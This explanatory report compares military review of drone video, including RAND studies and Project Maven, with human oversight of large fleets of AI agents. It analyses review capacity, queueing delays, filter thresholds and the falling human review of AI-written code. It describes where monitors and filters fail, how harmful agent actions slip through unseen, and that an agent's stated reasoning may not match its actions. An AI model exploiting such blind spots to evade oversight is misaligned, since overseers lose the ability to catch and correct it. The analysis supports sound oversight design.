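# Military review of sensor data as a precedent for human oversight of high-volume AI outputs

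## How militaries review sensor data and why AI agents raise a similar problem

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information with sensors and turning it into something commanders can use. The sensors include cameras, radars and radio receivers, and since the 2000s many have flown on drones. Somebody has to convert the raw signals into a form that people can study, work out what they mean, and get the results to whoever needs them. The armed forces call these jobs processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the volume of drone video grew so fast that it threatened to overwhelm the analysts, and the US military has been looking for ways to handle it ever since.

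Companies that build and use AI agents now face roughly the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Agents work faster than people can read, and a large organisation may have thousands running at once, so the people responsible for them cannot look at everything. The armed forces faced their version of this problem about twenty years earlier. How much of their experience applies to agents is less clear, since cameras and agents are very different.

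### One drone feed, from the camera to the ground unit

*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by Lance Menthe, Amado Cordova, Carl Rhodes and colleagues, describes how the US Air Force reviewed video from the Predator and Reaper drones it then flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND, a non-profit institution that runs studies for the Air Force, published the report.

A camera under the aircraft gives a sharp picture of a very small patch of ground, so crews compared it to looking through a soda straw. At 30 frames a second, the feed counts as full-motion video, meaning television-rate video from an aircraft, which an analyst traditionally watches live. RAND put the minimum at 24 frames a second, about the point where movement looks smooth to the eye. The pilot and the sensor operator, who aims the camera, usually sit together at a ground station on the other side of the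 world, such as the one at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. They point the camera where the "customer" wants it, usually the commander of a unit on the ground.

The same video goes to an exploitation crew at another site in the Distributed Common Ground System, a worldwide Air Force network. The crew has at least three members. One imagery analyst keeps "eyes on", watching that single feed continuously and doing nothing else. A second person communicates with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit. A supervisor oversees them both. Official standards called for seven people, but the larger sites typically had only three or four.

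Watching the video and communicating with others were separate jobs. RAND considered whether headsets would let one person do both, but nearly all communication happened in typed chat rooms. An analyst might have a dozen open at a time and couldn't read them without looking away from the video.

Suppose the analyst sees a man digging beside a road. The analyst calls it out, the communicator types it into the chat, and the ground unit can read it within seconds and ask for a closer look. One site in Kansas added a check by replaying the feed on a large wall screen with a delay of 20 to 30 seconds, so that a colleague or the supervisor could look at the moment again and confirm or correct the first reading. The crew used a TiVo, a home video recorder. RAND later heard that all the Air National Guard sites had adopted the practice.

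Analysts send out mostly text. Their main product is the live exchange with the ground unit, and the written report that follows is largely a record of it, often with lines pasted from the chat. Some crews had a report editor, and analysts could work with the editor quite informally. RAND's researchers watched one analyst hand over a sketch on a sticky note to show which screenshots to use for an hour-old incident. The video itself generally stayed inside the network. Incident reports cover what somebody noticed or expected, so an outsider who has only the report cannot find what the analyst missed.

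In *Rethinking the Information Paradigm*, Kemp (2018) described military review of sensor data as a linear path from sensor to analyst to end user, with most of the human labour near the beginning. Kemp, a retired Air Force colonel, thought this was sustainable for counterinsurgency but doubted that it would scale to a faster war. He wanted machines to handle the early stages and people to work at later ones.

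### What an AI agent leaves for people to check

AI agents have no settled definition, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines elements of several existing ones. A typical agent works in a loop. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a payment page, for example, a language model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The software around the model carries out that action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. This continues until the model reports that it has finished.

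A person can review this work at several points. Before certain actions, the software may stop and display a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one step, such as deleting a folder. It usually also keeps a log of the steps. At the end there is a finished output, such as a report, a spreadsheet, or a code change that a colleague can read before it goes into the product. The prompt shows a single step without its context, while the log has all the context but may run to thousands of lines. Someone who reads only the finished output is in much the same position as the outsider with the incident report.

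Logs also have gaps. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports findings from Nudge Security, a firm that tracks the AI tools inside its customers' systems. Many agents in those systems used the credentials of the employee who built them. Their actions appeared in the logs under the employee's name, so a reviewer could not easily tell who had done what.

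Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, raises a different complaint in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026). A conventional log might record that an agent changed the tolerance on a turbine blade but not why. He wants companies to store the agent's written reasoning in a record that nobody can alter, like a flight recorder. This would help a reviewer only to the extent that the written reasoning matches what actually produced the action, which Tidwell assumes it does.

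### Approval, monitoring and audit

The timing of a check determines what it can achieve. When an action needs a person's approval, a refusal prevents the harm entirely, but every item is delayed and takes a little of that person's attention. With monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person or a program watches and can interrupt it, but interrupting can't prevent what the agent has already done. An audit happens afterwards, so it can't prevent harm directly, but it can reveal patterns that no single step would show, and it may come in time to undo the damage.

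The exploitation crew monitors events but has nothing to approve, since a man it sees by the road will dig whether or not the analyst agrees. Decisions to strike do need approval, but other people make them. RAND proposed sorting the analysts' work by time: some video needed attention within seconds or minutes, some could wait for hours or days, and deeper study of old footage could take weeks or months. The slower two kinds are close to an audit. Overseers of AI agents can configure the software to wait for approval, an option the video crew lacks with the people it watches.

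In practice, many users stop making the agent wait for approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a study of how people use Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, reports that experienced users switch to automatic approval more often. Among the longest-running sessions, the time that the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Users who approve automatically may still oversee the agent by monitoring its work, which can be sensible if they really are watching.

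Tidwell goes further and calls the human reviewer of a fast agent a rubber stamp. He thinks people should audit the rules that constrain agents rather than individual transactions. He is writing an opinion piece and gives no measurements of how reviewers perform. His plan for introducing agents includes an early stage in which a person must explicitly approve every recommendation, so he still sees a use for approval while an organisation is learning what its agents do.

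### How much agent activity there is

Anthropic published the most detailed public figures in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reported. That is a little over 21,000 blocked actions for the month.

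A separate system checks the work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

These are a company's own figures, and both outlets took them from the same blog post. They give a good idea of volume but not of accuracy, because the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful actions got through or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

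Most organisations are far below this scale. Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. More than half of the organisations with agents had them on two or more platforms, so a security team might have to check several control panels. These figures cover only one vendor's customers, and the number of agents is a poor guide to workload because some agents may act far more often than others.

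The volume is easiest to see in code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May. Human programmers used to write most of that code, and their typing speed limited how much there was to review.

### The two processes side by side

Tidwell writes about agents in the defence industry but does not mention drone video, and RAND studied video crews more than a decade before today's agents existed. Comparing the two therefore requires drawing on literatures that developed separately. The table compares RAND's crew with Anthropic's arrangements because both descriptions are unusually specific.

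| | Drone video crew, about 2012 (RAND) | AI agents at Anthropic, August 2026 (Mint) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One camera on one aircraft | About 30,000 agents at any one time |
| Filter | No software filter; analysts watch all the video | Software screens every action, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week |
| Reviewer | One analyst with eyes on the screen, plus a communicator and a supervisor | Software for nearly everything; people for about 50 cases a week |
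| Decision | What to tell the ground unit, and whether to suggest a closer look | Software allows or blocks each action; people judge the cases that reach them |
| Consequence of a miss | Troops may meet a danger that nobody warned them about | A harmful action takes effect and may go unnoticed |

The two cases differ most in how much material is filtered out before a person sees it. In 2012 people watched all of the incoming video, even if they were tired or bored. At Anthropic, a person sees about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and far more transcripts are never flagged. Anthropic in effect has machines review the material first and people later, as Kemp wanted the Air Force to do. The classic exploitation crew is therefore a rather poor match for the oversight of a large fleet of agents, and a better one for a programmer watching a single agent. Oversight of a fleet is closer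 to what the military did next, when programmes such as the Pentagon's Project Maven used software to pick out objects in drone video.

### Drone lessons for other kinds of automation

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, has applied lessons from military drones to self-driving cars. As a doctoral student, she sat with drone operators in their trailers to study how they supervised aircraft. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (March 2026) summarises her argument that robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes. The operators she studied controlled the aircraft, whereas RAND's work concerns the people who analyse the video for ground units. Her work is no less relevant to AI agents, because their supervisors often have to steer the agent as well as inspect its output.

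Cummings's point about workload carries over most directly to AI agents. Someone watching many drones can become overwhelmed in a crisis, and bored and less alert when nothing is happening. She expects the same of people who monitor robotaxis. Neither effect depends on the machine being a vehicle, so both should apply to a person watching twenty agents, although this is an inference that the robotaxi case does not test.

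The parallel is weaker for delay. In one incident, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video feed, when it had already turned red. A coding agent can usually wait safely until its supervisor answers. But if the files or accounts change while a request is waiting, the reviewer is approving an action for a situation that no longer exists.

Poor controls led to many drone crashes. In one case the operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. A badly worded permission prompt could similarly lead a user to allow something they didn't intend. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings recalls military accidents that came from confusion between pilot and computer: "You're not sure who's in control". Nudge Security's customers have a milder form of this problem when they cannot tell an employee's actions from an agent's.

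She also draws lessons about training and emergencies. The military rewrote its training once it understood what skills remote operators needed, but no regulation governs the qualifications of people who assist robotaxis. For agents, the comparison depends on the workplace, because the reviewer may be a senior engineer or a sales manager who built the agent that day. In emergencies such as lost contact, a drone may fly itself to a safe area or land. Stopping an agent is easier than landing an aircraft, but stopping it halfway through moving a database can leave things worse than finishing the move or never starting it.

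*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the comparison in the opposite direction, applying lessons from self-driving cars to AI in weapons. It argues that developers need real-world testing to find hidden failures and that relying on simulation alone could end in catastrophe. This advice fits AI agents fairly well. It also fits their reviewers, because a person who catches every planted error in a half-hour trial may do much worse on a normal workday with hundreds of harmless requests in the queue.

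## When outputs arrive faster than people can review them

### RAND's projection of 117,000 analysts

By 2012 the Air Force expected its drones to carry many more cameras within a few years, and RAND calculated how many people it would take to keep watching all the video. The Air Force counted its drones in combat air patrols. Each patrol used several aircraft to keep watch over an area or a mission around the clock, but supplied only one camera view at a time. Planners allowed up to 30 video analysts per view, because it takes about four people to fill each of the seven official seats day and night after accounting for shifts, leave and illness.

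New wide-area sensors would let one patrol produce many views at once. Gorgon Stare, a camera system for the Reaper drone, covers several square kilometres at two frames a second. It can send out ten or more video windows, each showing about as much ground as an ordinary drone camera. A later system called ARGUS might supply 65. RAND reproduced a forecast in which the total rose from fewer than 60 views to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, RAND calculated that 3,900 views would require 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. In fiscal 2011, about 4,750 people did processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) work for the drones.

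RAND called the result a fictitious "scare number". Counting only the seats that sites actually filled would cut it by about half, which RAND still thought was far too many. The bigger doubt was about the multiplication itself, which assumes that every window cut from a wide-area image needs the same crew as a drone feed. RAND treated that assumption as an open question.

Officials and journalists soon repeated similar numbers without these qualifications. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, Lt. Gen. Larry James, then the Air Force's ISR chief, told a conference that RAND had found a need for more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. In Air Force Magazine's *Focusing ISR* (2013), he gives the date as about 2015. The same article reports that RAND found a need for "110,000 new people", but RAND's total included existing staff. Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force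 Drown in Data?* (2012) reprinted RAND's growth charts without its warning that wide-area windows and ordinary drone feeds are only roughly comparable.

James said that the Air Force obviously couldn't hire 100,000 people, and used the number to argue for software that would watch the video. RAND had used it in much the same way. The number showed that the existing way of assigning crews could not continue, but a listener would have taken it for a forecast of how many people the Air Force would need.

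### What happened to the staff and the video

The workforce hardly grew between 2014 and 2021. *A Look Inside a Secret US Air Force Intelligence Center* (Weisgerber, 2014) put the 480th ISR Wing, which runs the Air Force's analysis network, at more than 6,000 airmen. The U.S. Air Force's official fact sheet, *480th ISR Wing*, gives the same figure in its 2019 and April 2021 editions. The wing also handles radio intercepts and other intelligence, so the number watching video was smaller.

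The amount of video is harder to determine. Weisgerber reported that the wing processed 460,000 hours of full-motion video in 2013, enough to fill about 52 screens day and night for a year. The Associated Press (2013) gave 1,600 hours a day, enough for about 67 screens. Neither report explains how it counted wide-area video, and one wide-area sensor may add few hours to the total but many windows. Still, both screen counts are close to the "fewer than 60" views that RAND started from and far below 3,900.

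One likely reason is that the large increase in views expected by 2015 depended on new sensors, and the Air Force bought few of them. In 2013 only a few Reapers carried Gorgon Stare, and Air Force Magazine reported that some of its funding was on hold. The U.S. Air Force's *Airborne Reconnaissance Systems*, a budget document for fiscal 2015, shows $14.9 million for developing Gorgon Stare in 2013, $10 million in 2014 and nothing planned after that. According to the same document, the Air Force still planned to spend about $29 million a year on wide-area imagery in general from 2017.

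The public record contains little about how well the 6,000 people coped with what they did receive. Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence*, found that many Air Force organisations could not regularly assess their surveillance. Those that did tended to count hours flown over a target rather than ask whether the information had helped anyone. That count would not show whether an exhausted analyst had only half-watched the video.

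### The capacity condition

RAND's multiplication is a special case of a condition that applies to any kind of review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a given period, such as a day. L is the reviewer time each item takes at the depth the organisation requires, and C is the total reviewer time available in that period. If V × L is larger than C, either some items get no review or reviewers spend less time on each than they should. The ratio C/(VL) is the share of the required work that the reviewers can do.

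An hour of live video takes an hour to watch, so an analyst can't catch up by working faster. Someone reviewing an AI agent's actions can always read faster to keep pace, but this also makes it easier to read carelessly.

Naito adds two more symbols for errors. Let p be the probability that an item contains an error, and d the probability that review detects an error when there is one. Then out of V items, Vp contain errors, reviewers catch Vpd of them, and

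Vp(1 − d)

get through. When volume outgrows capacity, V rises and d falls, so the number of missed errors rises for both reasons. The organisation sees only the Vpd errors that somebody caught, and that number may not change at all.

How far d falls when people hurry has to be measured. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. So time pressure seems to have made them more lenient as well as less careful. Patent applications are very different from an agent's commands, so the effect may not be the same size there.

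Naito describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is hardly in doubt, but L is difficult to measure and may not stay constant. Naito divides L into identifying what kind of statement an output is, judging whether it is right, and acting on that judgement, for example by writing a reasoned refusal. A more accurate AI system may shorten the judging, partly because reviewers check less when they rarely find errors. It doesn't shorten the other two steps, and if it leads people to accept more outputs, they will have more follow-up work.

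### An organisation with 100,000 actions a day

Suppose an organisation's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, 20 of which are harmful, and it employs 20 people to review the actions. A proper check takes two minutes, and each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking in a working day.

Checking all 100,000 actions at two minutes each would take about 3,333 hours, a day's work for about 556 people reviewing for six hours each. The 20 reviewers available can supply 120 hours a day, enough to check 3,600 actions properly, or 3.6% of the total. If they look at every action, they have about 4.3 seconds for each.

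Neither option is good. If the reviewers pick 3,600 actions at random and never make a mistake, they will find 3.6% of the harmful ones, or 0.72 of the 20 each day on average. If they instead glance at every action for 4.3 seconds, they might find a larger share when the harm is obvious, as with a command to delete a whole customer database. But they would almost never catch a harmful action that looks harmless until someone opens the file it refers to.

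Now suppose the agents' output doubles to 200,000 actions a day, while the share of harmful actions stays the same and there are still 20 reviewers. There are now 40 harmful actions a day, and the reviewers can check 1.8% of all actions. They still catch an average of 0.72 harmful actions a day, but they miss about 39 instead of about 19. A manager who tracks only the number caught will see no change.

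### Delay near full capacity

Meeting the capacity condition on average isn't enough, because work arrives unevenly. Take a single reviewer who needs two minutes per item on average and so can finish 30 an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the reviewer takes items in order. If λ items arrive per hour and the reviewer can finish μ per hour, the average time from arrival to completion, in hours, is

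1/(μ − λ)

With 24 arrivals an hour, the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is 10 minutes, including two minutes for the review itself. The average rises to 20 minutes with 27 arrivals and a full hour with 29, even though the reviewer can in principle still keep up. At 30 or more, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average.

The reason is that a reviewer working closer to capacity takes longer to recover from a busy spell. Suppose a reviewer can handle 30 items an hour and ten extra items arrive together. If 24 items normally arrive each hour, the reviewer has room for six more and clears the extra ten in about an hour and 40 minutes. If 29 arrive each hour, there is room for only one more, so clearing the extra ten takes about ten hours, and another busy spell will probably come before then. If a manager sees that a reviewer is idle for a fifth of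 the day and raises the load from 24 to 29 items an hour, the reviewer gets 21% more work done, but everyone waits six times as long.

Waits in real review teams can be shorter or longer than this model predicts. Twenty reviewers who share one queue will keep people waiting less at the same load, because one of them is usually about to become free. But agents' requests may come in bursts, for example when everyone starts work in the morning, which makes waits longer. In either case, delays rise steeply close to full load. A team that plans to use every minute of its reviewers' time should therefore expect users to complain about delays and reviewers to feel pressure to approve things quickly.

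### Four ways to close the gap

An organisation that does not meet the capacity condition can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each item, send fewer items to people, or slow down the source. In the example, relying on only one of these would require changing it by a factor of about 28, to 556 reviewers, 4.3 seconds per action, a filter that keeps 96.4% of actions from reaching reviewers, or agents that take only 3,600 actions a day.

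Spreading the change over all four looks more manageable. If each one changes by a factor of 2.3, the organisation needs 46 reviewers who spend 52 seconds on each item. Its agents take about 43,500 actions a day, and a filter passes about 18,900 of them to reviewers. This is still a large change, and it assumes that a 52-second check is good enough and that the filter misses few harmful actions. The organisation would have to test both assumptions.

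Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy, but growth in the load cancels it out fastest. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays when the load exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years, while permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate works much better, because cutting a moderate growth rate roughly in half doubles the time left before the load exceeds capacity.

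Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how much people submit. A company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them, or make them wait for approval, which automatically slows their output. If every action in the example needed approval, the agents would be limited to 3,600 actions a day. Few companies would accept that for everything, so they have to choose which actions should wait for approval. RAND's proposal to sort drone video by urgency was a similar form of triage.

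### What one company did when its code output tripled

The best evidence on which of these remedies an organisation chooses comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can comment on and approve before it is merged into the product.

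The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. According to the company's own labels, AI had written about 90% of them. AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they could attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

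The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewing each one properly probably took longer. In Naito's terms, V tripled and L probably rose, while C grew by perhaps half.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
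| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company used three of the four remedies. It had more reviewers, it sent fewer changes to people, and the median reviewer handled the extra load almost entirely by approving without comment. That reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The smaller share of reviews with comments doesn't prove that people stopped reading, since a reviewer may read carefully and find nothing wrong. The fourth remedy, slowing the source, was never likely because the company had set out to speed it up.

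Percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the shares and the volume start from about the same months, the number with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Delays changed much as the queue calculation would suggest. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from start to finish before volume rose, and at least 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours. Delay across all merged changes did fall back, because many of them no longer waited for a person. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around its reviewers, who did not get faster.

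One enthusiastic company with an unlimited AI budget may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a broader sample of public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got a formal review from someone other than the author, and this hardly changed over the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for much of it.

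People who run whole fleets of agents stand out more clearly, with a review rate below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so some of the gap reflects who these people are and how they work. But the rate fell further as their use of AI grew.

### Whether quality held

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the usual warning signs did not appear. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. Developers opened more bug fixes after merging an AI-written change, but new features increased by nearly as much. They were doing more work in general, with no clear sign that they were fixing more faulty code.

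This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't collapse. If human comments had been catching serious faults in a fifth of all changes, removing that many comments should have caused a noticeable rise in reverts. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same faults, or perhaps people focused on the riskiest changes and let the easy ones through. Human review may also have been catching fewer faults than engineers think.

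But flat reverts don't show that quality held. People revert a change only after they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. A payment page that crashes gets reverted within the hour, but a security hole may remain for a year. Code that is merely hard to understand may never be reverted, even if it slows down everyone who works on it later. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

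Reverts are also closer to Vpd, the errors people caught, than to Vp(1 − d), the errors they missed. If engineers understand less of the code because they read less of it, they may notice fewer faults, and the revert rate could stay flat or fall while the code gets worse. Even if a steady rate means the proportion of faulty changes hasn't risen, the company would be shipping about three times as many of them, because volume has tripled.

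## Automatic filtering before human review

An organisation that cannot review everything has to choose what its reviewers look at. A person who knows which work is urgent can choose, or software can examine every item first. The Air Force's advisers began with a person choosing because they did not think the software was ready.

### A supervisor chooses what to watch live

RAND called its plan to sort drone video by urgency "PED triage". RAND wanted analysts to keep watching every feed live while they could, because it considered a significant rate of misses unacceptable when troops were in contact with an enemy. But it expected the volume of video to eventually make watching every feed live impossible.

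RAND proposed assigning crews to areas such as Baghdad instead of giving each aircraft's video its own crew. An area crew would handle the urgent video, and would grow or shrink with the missions on the ground. The other analysts would form an analytical pool for work that could wait. The area crew's supervisor would first nominate some video for live viewing. A recorder would store the rest, and analysts would go through it later, mostly in fast-forward.

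RAND illustrated the plan with an invented day in Baghdad. At midnight the crew has five members, one of whom watches video from a single Reaper. By noon it has ten, because two teams are clearing roads of bombs and another aircraft is using radar to look for vehicles near the river. At 16:30 a ground unit reports mortar fire. The supervisor has an analyst search recent wide-area video for the flash of the launcher, then brings in more people from the pool to support the two patrols heading for the site. The crew peaks at 14 and is back to five by the end of the day.

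This reduces staffing needs less than it seems to, because anyone who joins the crew at 16:30 must already be on duty. The Air Force benefits because they can do slower work until then.

A strength of this kind of triage is that crews can return to recorded video, as in the mortar search, where nobody had reported the flash when it happened. The weakness is that the supervisor mostly chooses by mission, before anyone knows what the video contains. A feed over a quiet road would go to the recorder even on the day somebody buried a bomb there. Triage was needed because people couldn't examine all the video, so choosing by content requires something else to do it.

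### Project Maven and the move to software

A second RAND study, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* by Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), recommended using software to direct analysts to the significant frames of a video. It advised the military to concentrate on specific targets and environments, and to use simpler techniques that were nearly ready. One was background subtraction, in which software separates whatever is moving or new from the unchanging scene behind it. This can pick out a truck on an empty road, but it can't show what the driver is doing.

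Cordova and colleagues also wanted standard tests on "truthed" video, meaning footage with a reliable record of what it shows. Without such a record, a tester can check the objects the software found but cannot count the ones it missed.

In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, set up the team that became known as Project Maven. Its first job was to automate part of the work on drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. According to the defence news outlet C4ISRNET, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who led the effort, told reporters that the shortage was now more in processing, exploitation and dissemination than in aircraft.

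Col. Drew Cukor, the programme manager, described three steps. Detection draws a box around each object. Classification labels the object, with a level of confidence. Alerting notifies the analyst when a particular kind of object appears, such as a white pickup truck, the vehicle that forces around Mosul were most often chasing. He hoped that later versions would also recognise activities, and would eventually find everyone in a city who was digging a hole, without analysts searching thousands of hours of video.

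C4ISRNET reported that the team started with small tactical drones because the fewest analysts worked on their video. This was sensible because a filter that misses half the trucks does less damage where few people were looking for them than where it replaces an analyst who would have seen them.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The first public accuracy figures came from a December 2017 trial in the Middle East, using video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that this rose to around 80% after little more than a week and several software updates.

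Later figures are less impressive. Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, a summary of New York Times reporting on Maven in Ukraine, cites Bloomberg's finding that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and only 30% in snow. Finding tanks in several kinds of imagery is a different task from labelling cars in one drone's video, so these figures don't show that the software got worse after 2017.

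It is also unclear what "correctly" means. Suppose a street has 100 cars, and the software draws boxes around 50 of them and labels 40 of those as cars. It has correctly labelled 80% of the objects it boxed but only 40% of the cars on the street. Someone who plans to stop watching the video needs the second figure and the number of false alarms per hour. The published reports give neither. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

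The figure for snow matters for any filter because it shows that detection can halve when conditions change. An analyst who receives fewer alerts on a snowy morning can't tell from the alerts alone whether there are fewer tanks.

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, thinks the military has been too slow to rely on software such as Maven. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026), she credits Maven with sharply reducing manual scanning and letting analysts supervise instead. Yet across US intelligence and defence, analysts still mostly scan images and identify objects by hand. She blames institutions more than technology, and points out that analysts have little official guidance on how to use confidence scores. Secrecy rules also keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model when an adversary changes its equipment or camouflage.

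Pierson writes that models can outperform people at detection but gives no figures, and the tank results are evidence against the claim. The models may well have improved since. Still, an analyst who doesn't know how often the software misses a missile launcher has a good reason to keep searching the sensor data directly.

### Score, threshold, decision

A filter for AI agents can work much like Maven's alerts. When an agent proposes an action, software scores how likely the action is to be harmful, say from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold set by the organisation, perhaps 0.3, the action proceeds without human review. Otherwise, the software holds the action and escalates it to a reviewer.

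Listing the files in a folder might score 0.01, and deleting a customer database 0.95. Most of the difficult cases fall between these, such as an agent's request to delete a folder that is probably temporary. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stop more harmful actions, but also more harmless ones. The organisation can choose the threshold, but only a better filter will stop more harmful actions and fewer harmless ones at the same time.

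Suppose the organisation whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, uses a filter that catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones.

- The filter flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions (20 × 0.9).
- It also flags about 2,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones (99,980 × 0.02).
- Reviewers therefore receive about 2,018 actions, of which one in 112 is harmful.
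- The other two harmful actions pass, and reach nobody.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the filter's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, the harmful share of what it flags is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Because b is only 0.0002, most flagged actions are false alarms. Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of flagged actions that are harmful, to one in 101. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it much more, to about one in 57.

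The filter is still very useful. At two minutes each, 2,018 actions take about 67 hours to review, well within the 120 hours a day that the organisation's reviewers have.

### Multiplying the two detection rates

A flagged action still has to get past a person. If reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful actions that the filter sends them, the detection rate of the whole system is

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

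On average, the organisation stops 10.8 of the 20 harmful actions each day, or 54%. That is 15 times the 0.72 that perfect reviewers would find by checking at random, but much less than the 90% that a manager might quote after reading only the filter's test results.

Of the 9.2 harmful actions that take effect, the filter misses 2 and reviewers approve 7.2. Improving human review should therefore take priority over improving the filter here. A perfect filter would raise the system's detection rate only to 60%, while reviewers who caught 90% of the harmful actions flagged to them would raise it to 81%.

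The 60% has to be measured on reviewers working through the flagged queue. If a company measures them on obvious examples in a training session, the product will be too high. Reviewers may also do worse when 111 of every 112 items are harmless.

### A more sensitive filter can catch less

Lowering the threshold far enough makes the filter miss almost nothing, but it also gives reviewers more actions to check. The table compares three invented settings for the same organisation, assuming that reviewers spend two minutes on each action and recognise 60% of the harm they check.

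| Filter setting | Flagged per day | Harmful actions among them | Review time needed | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 516 | 16 | 17 hours | 9.6 |
| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 2,018 | 18 | 67 hours | 10.8 |
| 95% detection, 6% false alarms | 6,018 | 19 | 201 hours | 6.8 |

Reviewers stop the least harm under the most sensitive setting, even though it flags the most, because it needs 201 hours of review and only 120 are available. They can check about 60% of the flagged actions. The table is calculated as if they pick these at random and let the rest through at the end of the day.

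Reviewers can avoid most of this loss by starting with the highest scores. They would then generally reach the actions that a stricter setting would have flagged, and spend the remaining time on less suspicious ones. The organisation could also hold unreviewed actions overnight, but the backlog would grow every day.

The strictest setting may be better than it looks, because it gives reviewers enough time to spend 14 minutes on each flagged action instead of two. If the extra time lets them recognise 70% of the harm, they will stop 11.2 harmful actions a day, more than at any other setting in the table. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the filter, and an engineer who considers only the filter will probably set the threshold too low.

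### Why misses produce no feedback

When a reviewer opens a flagged action and finds it harmless, the organisation can record a false alarm, and if there are too many of them, users will complain until somebody adjusts the filter. But when the filter passes a harmful action, nobody opens it, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest of the 97,982 actions that passed that day.

Reviewers can't detect the problem from their queue either. Suppose the agents actually take 40 harmful actions a day, and the filter catches only 45% of them. It still flags 18 harmful actions and about 2,000 harmless ones. Reviewers see the same number of items and the same proportion of harmful ones as before, but the filter misses 22 harmful actions a day instead of two.

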